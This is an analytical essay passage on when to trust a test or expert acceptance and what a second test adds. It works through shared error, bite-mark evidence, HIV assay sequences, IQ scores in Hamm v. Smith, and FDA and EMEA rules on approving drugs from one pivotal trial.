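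Deference can also produce more accurate decisions. Suppose half of all proposed methods are sound, and an expert committee accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The odds that an accepted method is sound are 9 to 1. A judge who is right 75% of the time then reviews the method independently and concludes that it is unsound. That opinion divides the odds by three, to 3 to 1, so the method is still probably sound. The judge should defer unless they have found something that the committee missed.

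This argument depends on the committee rejecting most bad methods. If it accepts 60% of them, the odds after acceptance are only 1.5 to 1, and the judge's doubts bring them down to 1 to 2. A committee that has never rejected or withdrawn a method therefore deserves less deference than one that regularly does.

Bite-mark comparison shows what can happen when nobody does the first review properly. A forensic dentist compares an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court admitted such a comparison while acknowledging that identifying people from their bites was not an established science. The marks were unusually clear, and the trial judge, who heard the case without a jury, could check the experts' comparison against models, photographs and X-rays. Other courts later cited the case when they admitted much weaker bite-mark evidence. In 1992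 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after hearing that his teeth matched a bite on the victim. DNA evidence cleared him ten years later.

Bite-mark comparison failed PCAST's 2016 review of forensic methods. PCAST described an exercise in which certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to decide if each was a human bite. They agreed unanimously on four. The method therefore had a serious reproducibility problem even before examiners tried to identify whose teeth made a mark.

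Long acceptance of a method is much stronger evidence when each body examined the method independently. If twenty courts had each examined bite marks independently, and each ruling had tripled the odds that the method was sound, the odds would have risen more than three-billion-fold. If nineteen of them had followed the first, the odds would only have tripled. This is another form of shared error. Lawyers who rely on a long line of rulings should be able to say which of those courts looked at the data.

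Acceptance can also be hard to withdraw, because examiners have built careers on the method and prosecutors would have to reopen convictions they won with it. A fixed review date would help, as would a rule that new error data automatically trigger a review, and judges could apply either one without being statisticians.

### Whether acceptance is a separate condition

Someone who already has all the validation data and the results of a good ring trial learns almost nothing about a method's accuracy from a committee's acceptance of it, because the committee looked at the same evidence. For people without the data or the training to read it, acceptance is a useful sign that the other two conditions are probably met, though how useful depends on the committee.

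Acceptance by a governing body is needed even when the evidence is available, because a validation study can't determine how many mistakes are tolerable. WADA's target of one false alarm in 10,000 is a judgement about how many clean athletes it is willing to punish in order to catch dopers. A lower decision limit for growth hormone would catch more dopers but also ban more innocent people. Neither side in *Veerpalu* disputed the target, so the panel did not question it.

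Acceptance matters most when the person relying on the test isn't the one harmed if it is wrong. A patient may decide to trust an unapproved blood test and live with the consequences, but a federation that ends someone else's career needs the authority to choose the error rate as well as evidence that its test achieves it. Acceptance is then a separate condition, but it can't make up for missing evidence on the other two conditions.

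## What a second test adds

Even a test that meets all three conditions will sometimes be wrong, and many people would refuse to end a career or release a product on one result. Their argument usually has three premises:

1. Every test makes errors.
2. High-stakes decisions require a lower error rate than one test can give.
3. A second test lowers the error rate.

If all three hold, nobody should make a high-stakes decision on a single test.

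### How much error is too much

Every test can err, and so can any combination of tests. If the possibility of error were enough to rule out a decision, no amount of testing would permit one. The case for a second test therefore depends on how much error is acceptable in the decision and how much error the second test would remove.

Whether high stakes require a lower error rate depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the worked example does require a lower error rate, because clearing an item takes odds of 99 to 1 and a pass gives only 76 to 1. But for a dying patient with one new drug left to try, taking a harmful drug may shorten life by several months, and going without a good one may shorten it by as many. The stakes are very high, yet the decision threshold is close to 50%, so one decent test could be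 enough.

Large stakes on both sides strengthen the case for a second test. If both losses double, the threshold for acting stays the same, but preventing an error is worth twice as much, while the test costs no more. An official who already has enough evidence to act can therefore still have good reason to get more first.

### Two passes instead of one

In the worked example, 760 safe items and 10 unsafe ones pass the first test. If a second test is equally good and makes its errors independently, 722 of the safe items and, on average, half an unsafe item will pass it too. The odds that an item that passes both tests is safe are then 1,444 to 1.

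Suppose that half the unsafe items that pass the first test also pass the second. Five unsafe items then get through, and the second pass raises the odds to only 144 to 1, multiplying them by 1.9 instead of 19. That is still enough for an official who needs 99 to 1, but the odds would fall short if more than about 73% of those unsafe items passed again.

The cause is shared error. Any two laboratories using the nitrogen method, for example, would both have missed the melamine in Chinese milk. Validating each test separately doesn't reveal the overlap, because it would correctly show only that each test clears 5% of unsafe items. Researchers have to run both tests on the same unsafe items and count how many of the first test's misses also pass the second. With 200 unsafe items, the first test would miss only about ten. If five of those ten passed the second test, the 95% confidence interval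 for the overlap would run from 19% to 81%, and the corresponding odds that an item is safe after passing both tests would range from 89:1 to 386:1.

An official who suspects that the two tests share many of their errors may do better to improve the first test than to add a second. Cutting the first test's false clearances from 5% to 2% gives odds of 190 to 1 after a single pass, which is better than two passes when the tests share half their errors.

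If all ten unsafe items also passed the second test, the odds that a passing item is safe would fall slightly, from 76 to 1 to 72 to 1, because the test would still fail 38 safe items. Passing the second test would then be weak evidence that an item was unsafe.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess critical software often support one safety claim with two separate arguments, which they call legs. A British defence standard suggested that one leg should be a logical proof and the other statistical testing. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compared using two legs with the older practice of making systems more reliable by including differently designed parts.

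Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second line of argument, or "leg", adds to confidence in the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the system and use an "oracle" to decide whether each output is correct. In the other leg, they prove that the program matches its specification. Littlewood and Wright modelled an expert's beliefs with six linked variables and considered the best case, in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds.

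In one reasonably plausible software example, adding a proof cut the doubt an expert had after testing to a third, whereas an independent second pass in the worked example cuts doubt to about a nineteenth. The proof and the tests aren't independent, because a mistake in the specification is likely to also affect the oracle, which determines whether a test result is correct. Engineers could then prove that the program meets its specification, and the program could pass its tests, even though it does the wrong thing.

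Littlewood and Wright warned against assuming that two legs that each give 90% confidence give 99% together, a figure that comes from multiplying the two 10% doubts. Even independent legs may not reach it, because each 90% already includes what the expert believed beforehand. If the expert started at 80% and each leg alone would raise this to 90%, both would raise it only to 95%.

They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of programs are safe, and that 10% of programs, safe or not, have a lax specification that any program can satisfy. Testing and proof each catch every unsafe program when the specification is sound, but every program passes both when it is lax. All the safe programs pass the tests, but proofs are difficult, so engineers can prove only one in five safe programs with a sound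 specification.

Of 10,000 programs, 8,000 safe ones and 200 unsafe ones pass the tests, so the odds that a passing program is safe are 40 to 1. Engineers then prove that 2,240 of the safe ones and all 200 of the unsafe ones meet their specifications, which lowers the odds to 11 to 1. Without the tests, a successful proof would have raised the odds from 4 to 1 to 11 to 1. After the tests, it lowers them because a proof is much easier when the specification is lax, so its success is a reason to distrust the tests.

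Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. A regulator can guard against it by asking what else would explain a favourable result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that high confidence is hard to reach when every claim in an argument must hold. It suggests studying whether diverse sub-arguments could raise confidence in claims about AI systems.

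### The variety-of-evidence thesis

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. The belief that different tests are better than repeated ones is a specific case of this. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged the thesis in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives random answers. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reads positive 20% of the time whatever the truth. Two positive readings from the same instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.1 for two positive readings from separate instruments. Repeating the test on the same instrument gives stronger evidence here because a random instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the agreement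 is evidence that the instrument works.

François Claveau replied in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. Suppose that 20% of unreliable instruments are stuck on positive and the rest are stuck on negative. A second reading from the same instrument then adds nothing, and the likelihood ratio stays at 2.25. Positive readings from two different instruments still give 5.1, which is stronger support. Claveau defended the thesis only in part, since he also found that making partly independent sources more independent doesn't always strengthen the support they give.

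Claveau's assumption seems closer to the truth for the tests a regulator is likely to use. A laboratory that has shown good repeatability has already ruled out most random error, so the remaining error is mainly bias. Also, repetition can beat variety in Bovens and Hartmann's model only if the instrument is less than 50% likely to be reliable, and few regulators would consider such a test.

### What to do when the tests disagree

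Anyone who orders a second test needs a rule for combining the results. The table applies four rules to the 1,000 items in the worked example, assuming that all the tests are equally good and independent.

| Rule for clearing an item | Unsafe items cleared (of 200) | Safe items stopped (of 800) | Odds that a cleared item is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 10 | 40 | 76 to 1 |
| Pass both of two tests | 0.5 | 78 | 1,444 to 1 |
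| Pass at least one of two tests | 19.5 | 2 | 41 to 1 |
| Pass at least two of three tests | 1.5 | 6 | 548 to 1 |

Requiring both passes nearly eliminates false clearances but almost doubles false alarms. Accepting either pass does the reverse. Whether a second test lowers "the error rate" therefore depends on which error the official means. Compared with one test, requiring both passes prevents 9.5 false clearances and causes 38 more false alarms, so it is better only if a false clearance is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If half the unsafe items that pass the first test also pass the second, a false clearance has to be more than 7.6 times as bad.

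Using the majority result of three tests reduces both false positives and false negatives, but it requires an extra test. The improvement also depends on the tests failing on different items, because a majority vote can't correct an error that all three tests make.

### Three assays for HIV

Health officials designed the sequence of tests for HIV to avoid shared error. Since 2019 the World Health Organization has recommended that health workers diagnose HIV only after three different assays in a row are reactive. If the first assay isn't reactive, the worker reports a negative result. If later results conflict, the person usually has to come back for another test after 14 days.

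WHO asks for assays with at least 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and for a sequence in which at least 99% of positive diagnoses are right. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 1% have HIV. With assays that just meet the requirements and make independent errors, the results would be:

| Assays that have reacted | People with HIV | People without HIV | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
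| One | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| Two | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| Three | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Two assays would be enough if 5% of those tested had HIV, because more than 99% of positive diagnoses would be correct. WHO once recommended two assays for places where at least 5% of those tested had the virus. As treatment reached more people, people with undiagnosed HIV became a smaller share of those tested, and WHO extended the three-assay sequence to every country.

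The table assumes that the assays make different mistakes. Most of them detect a patient's antibodies with proteins from the virus, called antigens. If two brands use the same antigens, a harmless antibody may cause a false reaction on both. WHO therefore advises health programmes to choose combinations that are unlikely to share false reactions. If half the people with a false reaction on one assay also reacted falsely on the next, about 50 healthy people would react to all three, and a third of the diagnoses would be wrong.

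The sequence does little for people whose infection the first assay misses, because they get a negative result and no second test. Adding a different antibody assay wouldn't help someone infected last week, because no antibody assay can detect an infection before the body makes antibodies. Health workers have to test the person again later or look for the virus itself.

### Two out of three for skin allergy

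Toxicologists use a majority rule to identify chemicals that cause skin allergies. The OECD's *Guideline No. 497*, adopted in 2021, combines methods to overcome some of their individual limits. Its simplest approach uses three laboratory methods, each covering a different step in how an allergy develops. One measures how much a chemical reacts with fragments of protein. Another shows whether it switches on a protective response in skin cells, and the third detects whether it causes signs of activation on cells that resemble immune cells. If two methods agree, their result decides the classification.

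The rule treats a reading just above a cut-off like one far above it, even though a repeat of the closer one might fall below the cut-off. According to the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026), experts from Germany, Switzerland and industry addressed this by using the original validation studies to calculate a borderline range for each method. The skin-cell method, for example, is positive if the response is at least 1.5 times normal, and its borderline range runs from 1.35 to 1.67. By default, a chemical now gets a classification only if two methods agree and neither result is borderline.

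This change reduced false clearances but slightly increased false alarms. It also left up to 17% of chemicals without a conclusion, and these need more data. Regulators who worry most about false clearances may prefer another version that counts borderline positives as positive but treats borderline negatives as uncertain, which makes it easier to call a chemical an allergen than to clear it.

Although the three methods measure different things, they seem to share a weakness that a majority vote can't correct. British and Danish scientists compared them with a mouse test and found that each detected fewer allergens among chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Sensitivity fell by 17% to 29%, depending on the method. Danish officials suspected that these chemicals hardly dissolved in the watery liquids the laboratories used, so too little reached the cells.

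Later evidence counted against the Danish explanation. Most of the fat-soluble chemicals that the cell methods missed were toxic to the cells in at least one of those methods, so the cells must have been exposed. Human data suggested that the mouse test often misclassified harmless fat-soluble chemicals as allergens. The three methods may therefore have been right about some of the chemicals they appeared to miss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 12 of the fat-soluble chemicals had usable human classifications, and only six of those were allergens.

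Computer predictions lost only 1% to 5% of their sensitivity on the same chemicals, but this may not justify adding them to the combination, because their developers had trained them on results from animals. If the mouse test is wrong about fat-soluble chemicals, the models may have learned its mistakes, and their agreement with it would be another case of shared error.

### Rules against relying on one score

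In education, professional bodies have adopted rules against relying on a single test. The American Educational Research Association's *Position Statement on High-Stakes Testing* (2000) opposes deciding whether a student moves up a grade or graduates "on the basis of test scores alone". Under the statement, students should at least have several chances to pass, and a student whose score may not reflect their true ability should have another way to show it.

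The statement rests on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference book that AERA publishes with two other American associations. In the 1999 edition, the associations wrote that a decision with a major impact on a student "should not be made on the basis of a single test score". In the 2014 edition, they wrote that such a decision should consider "not just scores from a single test but other relevant information". A committee of the three associations decides when the book needs revision. The *Testing Standards* web page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three, presents the 2014 edition as current and gives no date for a new one.

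The present wording gives students fairly weak protection. A school could look at a student's grades, give them almost no weight and refuse the diploma because of the exam. It could also require both good grades and a pass in the exam. The school would then have considered other information, but more students who deserved to graduate would fail to do so. To protect students from an unlucky exam score, the school has to let good grades make up for a low one.

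Retakes work like the rule that accepts any pass. If attempts are independent, a capable student who has a 10% chance of failing because of a bad day has only a 1% chance of failing twice. But a student who hasn't learned the material and has a 10% chance of passing by luck has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Retakes also do little for a student who fails each time for the same irrelevant reason, such as poor English in a mathematics exam. Another way to show ability, which AERA demands, addresses this shared error and is probably worth more to such a student than any number of retakes.

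### Five IQ scores and a death sentence

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama asked the US Supreme Court to let it execute a man whose five IQ scores were all slightly above the legal cut-off. The Court had ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities. To meet Alabama's definition, a defendant must prove on the balance of probability that they have an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulties in everyday life, and that both appeared before the age of 18.

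Joseph Clifton Smith, convicted of a murder committed in 1997, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. The score of 72 had an error range of 69 to 75. A federal judge called the case close, considered Smith's schooling and everyday abilities along with the scores, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether and how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without deciding that question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

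Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the case was poorly suited to making a rule. None of the expert witnesses had combined the scores with a formula, and both sides accepted that the Constitution doesn't prescribe one. She defended the judge's decision to consider the scores together with other evidence. She cited the Court's warning in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) that if a test is flawed, or examiners give it "in a consistently flawed manner", even consistent scores are not conclusive.

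Justice Alito dissented, with Justice Thomas joining in full and Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch in part. Alito listed three reasonable methods for assessing multiple scores: calculating a composite score, taking the median, or having an expert judge where the scores cluster. In his view, if a sound method gave an IQ above 70, a court could reject the claim on that ground alone. He responded to the warning in *Hall* by saying that a defendant can ask the court to disregard a flawed score. This works if somebody has noticed the flaw, but an error shared by several tests is hard to notice because the scores agree. In a separate dissent, Thomas called for the Court to overrule its 2002 decision.

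Smith's five scores average 74.6. If each has a standard error of 3 points, as his 72 did, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 3/√5, or 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 72.0 to 77.2. A single score of 74.6 would have had an interval from 68.7 to 80.5, so the four extra tests seem to rule out an IQ of 70.

Now suppose that all five scores also share the same error, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Outdated norms could cause this. An IQ test compares people with a sample tested years earlier, and average performance rose through much of the twentieth century, so old norms tend to inflate scores. The variance of the average is then 9/5 + 4 = 5.8, its standard error is 2.4, and the interval runs from 69.9 to 79.3, which again includes 70. Even a hundred more tests would leave a margin of almost 4 points on either side.

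Without any other information, the chance that Smith's true IQ is 70 or below would still be only about 3%. To make it more likely than not, the evidence from his everyday life would have to be about 35 times as probable if his IQ was 70 or below as if it was higher. Alito thought courts may not use such evidence to adjust an IQ estimate. Sotomayor replied that intellectual disability is a condition, not a number, and that psychologists don't diagnose it from scores alone. The justices disagreed more about whether the average of the five scores should decide the case than about how to calculate it.

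Alito and Sotomayor also disagreed about whether the scores were more likely to be too low or too high. Alito cited research that higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness or lack of effort can only lower a result. Sotomayor cited an association of disability professionals, which argued that several scores far below 100 suggest a true score even further below, because of "regression to the mean". That effect normally implies a true score closer to 100, since an extreme score tends to exaggerate how unusual a person is. The association's argument is stronger for composite scores, which can be lower than the average of their parts because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. If each pair of Smith's tests had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, his composite would be about 72 to 73.5.

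Rules that use only the most extreme score become less reliable as the number of tests grows. In 2023 the appeals court relied on the lower end of the range for Smith's lowest score, an approach it later disavowed. With one test, a man with a true IQ of 76 has a 16% chance of getting a score whose range reaches 70. With five tests, he has a 58% chance of getting at least one such score. Alabama suggested that courts could look only at the highest score, which creates the opposite problem. A man with a true IQ of 68 has a 25% chance of scoring above 70 on one test and a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five tests. These figures assume independent errors, but under either rule a lawyer could change the likely outcome by ordering more tests.

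The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) notes that the Court may return to the question in a more suitable case. Congress could restrict federal executions of people with particular IQ scores without waiting for the Court.

### The reply from cost and delay

A second test takes money and time that the decision-maker could spend on something else. Littlewood and Wright asked whether it is better to split a fixed budget between proof and testing or to spend it all on a larger test. The answer depends on how much error proof and testing share. Toxicologists have a similar problem with batteries of tests. In 2022, the OECD's national coordinators heard that scientists were considering many methods for detecting damage to the thyroid or the developing brain, but that laboratories might not need all of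 them every time.

Confirming a result takes few extra tests when that result is rare. In the HIV example, 10,000 people would need only about 400 further assays, because most need none after the first. Officials who want to confirm every pass need many more tests if most items pass. In the worked example, 770 of the 1,000 items would need a second test.

The delay caused by a second test can outweigh the test's benefit. Suppose a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm. One pass is then enough to clear an item, but an official could still require a second, independent pass. This would prevent 9.5 false clearances, which are as bad as 85.5 false alarms, but would wrongly stop 38 more safe items, leaving a net gain equal to avoiding 47.5 false alarms. The 722 safe items that pass both tests would also reach people later, and if the delay reduced the benefit of each by more than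 6.6%, the gain would disappear. For a product with 15 useful years ahead of it, that is a delay of about a year. If half the unsafe items that pass the first test also pass the second, a delay of less than two months would cancel the gain.

The objection is much weaker if a false clearance is 99 times as bad. Passing one test is then not enough to clear an item, so without a second test the official would stop all 800 safe items. An independent second test would let 722 of them through, and the delay would have to destroy about 93% of their benefit before stopping everything became the better choice. If half the unsafe items that passed the first test also pass the second, that figure falls to 31%, which still leaves time for a fairly slow second test.

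## Approving a drug on one pivotal trial

A pivotal trial is the main late-stage trial that has to show a drug works. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one at $30 million to $150 million, so a second is expensive. Drug regulators have argued for decades about when one pivotal trial is enough, and they have probably written the most detailed criteria that exist for relying on a single study.

### The European list of 2001

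The European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products (EMEA), now the European Medicines Agency, did not formally require companies to run two pivotal trials. It thought two or more were usually wise, especially if nobody knew how a drug worked or if trials in the same disease had often failed. A company with only one trial needed an exceptionally compelling result. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Application with 1. Meta-Analyses; 2. One Pivotal Study* (2001) lists eight things assessors would examine.

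A trial has internal validity when it shows no sign of bias, so that only the drug can explain a difference between the groups. Suppose a useless antidepressant causes a dry mouth. Patients and doctors can guess who is taking it, and their hopes may improve the treated group's scores. The drug would then be wrongly approved, and enrolling more patients would only make the wrong result look more certain.

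External validity means that the trial's patients are similar enough to the people who will take the drug. Without that similarity, even a correct result may not apply to them. If a trial excluded everyone over 70, it can't show much about a drug that doctors will mostly prescribe to 80-year-olds.

Requiring clinical relevance guards against approving a drug for a real but trivial benefit. Suppose a trial of 20,000 people finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by an average of half a millimetre of mercury. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, a useless drug would produce a result this good in far fewer than one in 1,000 trials. The drug almost certainly lowers blood pressure, but by too little to make any patient better off.

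Requiring statistical significance reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a drug's effect. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing, and trials usually have to reach p < 0.05. For a single trial, EMEA usually wants evidence "considerably stronger" than that, along with a narrow confidence interval. It doesn't set a threshold, because the strength required depends on the disease, the outcome and the amount of supporting data.

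EMEA lists data quality without explaining it, but it matters because missing records can change a trial's result. Suppose 150 of 500 patients on placebo died, and 100 of 500 on the drug were known to have died, but researchers lost touch with another 50 on the drug. If all 50 had died, the number of deaths would have been the same in both groups.

Internal consistency means that the benefit appears across patient groups chosen in advance and all the important outcomes. A benefit in only one group or outcome is more likely to be luck or a measurement fault. Assessors shouldn't demand perfect consistency, though. Suppose a drug works equally well for everyone and its trial has a 90% chance of detecting the expected benefit (90% power). If analysts split the patients into ten equal groups, the drug will appear harmful in at least one group about 81% of the time.

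EMEA also checks that no single hospital, or centre, dominates the result because it has so many of the patients or because its patients benefit so much. This guards against a result that depends on fraud, faulty equipment or unusual care in one place. An assessor can leave out each centre's data in turn and see whether the benefit remains. The check resembles a ring trial, except that all the centres follow the same protocol and so share any fault in it.

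The last item, plausibility, is a reminder to account for the starting probability. Forgetting it was the danger in Casey's positive screening result. The same good trial result is more likely to be luck when the drug has no believable way of working than when its biology is well understood.

EMEA sets almost no thresholds for meeting its criteria, so two assessors could apply the list to the same trial and disagree. But a company can't satisfy the list just by enrolling more patients, because statistical significance is the only one of the eight items that reliably improves with a larger trial.

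### From two trials to one in the United States

In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to show that a new drug works. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA generally took the plural to mean two trials. The agency outlines the later history in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a notice announcing new draft guidance.

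In 1997 Congress let the FDA approve a drug based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA issued guidance the next year with examples of such evidence. In limited circumstances it was also willing to rely on one large trial run in many hospitals with a strong result, such as longer survival, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “Substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), a lawyers' analysis on a legal news site.

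In 2019, the FDA drafted a replacement for its 1998 guidance. The draft added advice on rare diseases and on diseases with no effective treatment, and discussed when one trial could be legally and scientifically equivalent to two. In a further draft in 2023, the FDA proposed requiring more confirmatory evidence when the trial was less persuasive. It never finalised either draft, so the 1998 guidance is still the only final version.

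Approval on one pivotal trial has become common. Downing and colleagues (2014) found that a single pivotal trial supported 37% of the uses for which the FDA approved new drugs between 2005 and 2012. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reported that one has been the most common number of studies behind a new drug since 2017, though such approvals may still be less than half of the total. According to Prasad and Makary, single trials have supported the majority of cancer drug approvals.

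Prasad and Makary still thought it worth declaring one trial the default in February 2026, because companies were unsure when the FDA would accept one and people tend to stick with defaults. They said the agency might require another trial if a drug's mechanism was vague, if the first trial had a weakness, or if the outcome was short-term or a surrogate. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as a blood count in place of survival.

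### The revised draft of June 2026

Under the FDA's revised draft, reviewers can accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with a source of strong confirmatory evidence, or one "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from the drug's early trials. The draft largely drops the sliding scale, because either the trial or the supporting evidence now generally has to be strong. Almost every drug that reaches a pivotal trial has already been through early trials, so a company with a highly persuasive trial may not need to collect more evidence.

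Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out what the FDA expects of a highly persuasive trial. The trial should be relevant to American medical practice and show a large enough benefit on an outcome that matters to patients. It should also have strong statistics, largely consistent results and little missing data. The European list has a counterpart to each of these criteria. Plausibility is judged mainly from the confirmatory evidence.

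Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Latham & Watkins thinks it does. In 2019 the FDA wrote that two trials would be more convincing than one, but it now writes only that independent trials "can help" and that companies "may opt" to run more than one. Lawyers published by Mondaq think the draft makes one trial a routine choice but "does not explicitly endorse a single trial default". They expect the FDA's review divisions to keep a lot of discretion.

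If one trial is the default, a reviewer who wants a second has to explain why the drug is an exception. In practice, the draft favors this default, since a company asked for a second trial can propose a better-designed single trial instead. But reviewers may still recommend more than one trial, and the draft doesn't require them to treat one as the default.

### The acting commissioner's letter

Prasad left the FDA at the end of April 2026 and Makary left in May, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. Their departures raised doubts about whether the February article was ever official policy. DeGette (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that the agency's leaders had announced major policies in journal articles and podcasts. She had written to the FDA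 about three examples, which did not include the one-trial article.

Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, replied on 2 July in a letter included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026). DeGette had asked him to list every policy announcement since January 2025, and he referred her to the FDA's database of guidance documents. He wrote that an earlier article by Prasad and Makary on personalised treatments for rare genetic diseases "did not communicate FDA policy or interpretation of a regulatory issue". He also denied that an article by Prasad and three colleagues on a type of cell therapy for cancer was meant to communicate policy.

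Diamantas didn't mention the one-trial article, but his answer suggests that companies should look for the policy in the guidance database. In late August the FDA still listed the revised guidance there as a draft, "not for implementation". Comments were due by 22 September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October.

### The arithmetic of one trial and two

Prasad and Makary themselves give the statistical argument for two trials. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, because the 5% chance of error is split equally between the two directions. If two independent trials must both succeed, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.

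A regulator could get the same protection from one trial as from two by allowing it only a 0.000625 chance of a false positive. Suppose an ordinary trial has 500 patients and 90% power. If the drug works as expected, two such trials will both succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A single trial of 1,000 patients, held to that stricter limit, will succeed more often.

An ordinary trial succeeds if the measured benefit is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts a trial's result. For the trial to have 90% power, the expected benefit must be another 1.28 standard errors higher, or 3.24 in all.

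Doubling the number of patients divides the standard error by √2, so the same expected benefit is 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 standard errors.

The stricter standard requires a measured benefit of at least 3.23 standard errors. The larger trial fails only if chance lowers its result by more than 4.58 − 3.23 = 1.35 standard errors, which happens 9% of the time, so its power is 91%.

The last two columns of the table use Bayes' rule to give the odds that a drug works after it succeeds.

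| Plan | Patients | Chance that a useless drug succeeds | Chance that a working drug succeeds | Odds if half of drugs work | Odds if one in ten works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial, usual standard | 500 | 2.5% | 90% | 36 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| One ordinary trial, strict standard | 500 | 0.0625% | 51% | 809 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Two ordinary trials, both must succeed | 1,000 | 0.0625% | 81% | 1,296 to 1 | 144 to 1 |
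| One large trial, strict standard | 1,000 | 0.0625% | 91% | 1,460 to 1 | 162 to 1 |

If chance is the only concern, one large trial is better than two ordinary ones because it gives the same protection against useless drugs and rejects fewer good ones. A company could also match the 81% power of two trials with only about 800 patients in one trial. But if it cancels the second trial and keeps the usual standard for the first, a useless drug becomes 40 times as likely to succeed.

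The calculation assumes that the company planned one large trial from the beginning. EMEA doesn't let a company combine a positive trial with an inconclusive one afterwards to make up for the inconclusive result. The company also has to submit every relevant study, so it can't show the regulator only its best trial. The FDA likewise warns in the June draft that a trial showing harm or no effect could cast doubt on a successful one.

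### What more patients can't fix

Suppose 2% of trials have a hidden fault, such as broken blinding, that makes a useless drug look effective. One large trial held to the strict standard will then favour a useless drug 2.1% of the time, nearly always because of the fault. If faults in two ordinary trials are independent, both trials will favour the drug only 0.2% of the time. This reverses the ranking in the table, because relying on two trials now carries about a tenth of the risk of approving a useless drug.

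If both trials have the same design flaw, the figure rises back to 2.1%. A company that runs two trials should therefore use different investigators and hospitals and, if possible, a somewhat different design.

A trial can also give a correct answer that holds only under its own conditions. For example, the new drug may work only in combination with another medicine that most of the patients were already taking. Adding patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal this, just as more runs in one laboratory don't reveal that laboratory's bias. A large trial across several countries might reveal it if analysts compare the results between countries.

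### Two heart drugs that failed the second time

The heart failure drug vesnarinone shows the risk of relying on one trial. Feldman and colleagues reported in 1993 that it reduced deaths over six months by 62% (p = 0.002). In 1998, Cohn and colleagues reported a much larger trial in which the same daily dose, 60 milligrams, increased deaths by about one for every 25 patients who took it.

Amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, failed in a different way. In the PRAISE-1 trial, published in 1996, Packer and colleagues gave it or a placebo to 1,153 people with severe heart failure. The main outcome, death or a hospital stay for a serious heart or circulation problem, occurred in 39% of patients on the drug and 42% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). But among the 421 patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, the drug appeared to reduce the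 risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001). The researchers then ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, only in patients of that kind and found no benefit.

| Trial | Patients | Died on the drug | Died on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesnarinone, first trial | 477 | 5% | 14% |
| Vesnarinone, second trial | 3,833 (a third of them on a lower dose) | 23% | 19% |
| Amlodipine, PRAISE-1 subgroup | 421 | 22% | 35% |
| Amlodipine, PRAISE-2 | 1,654 | 34% | 32% |

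Applying the European list would have caught the amlodipine error, because PRAISE-1 missed its main outcome and the benefit appeared in only one group of patients. Applying a rule based on the p-value alone might not have, because the subgroup's result on deaths met the threshold of p < 0.00125, which corresponds to a 0.000625 chance of error in one direction.

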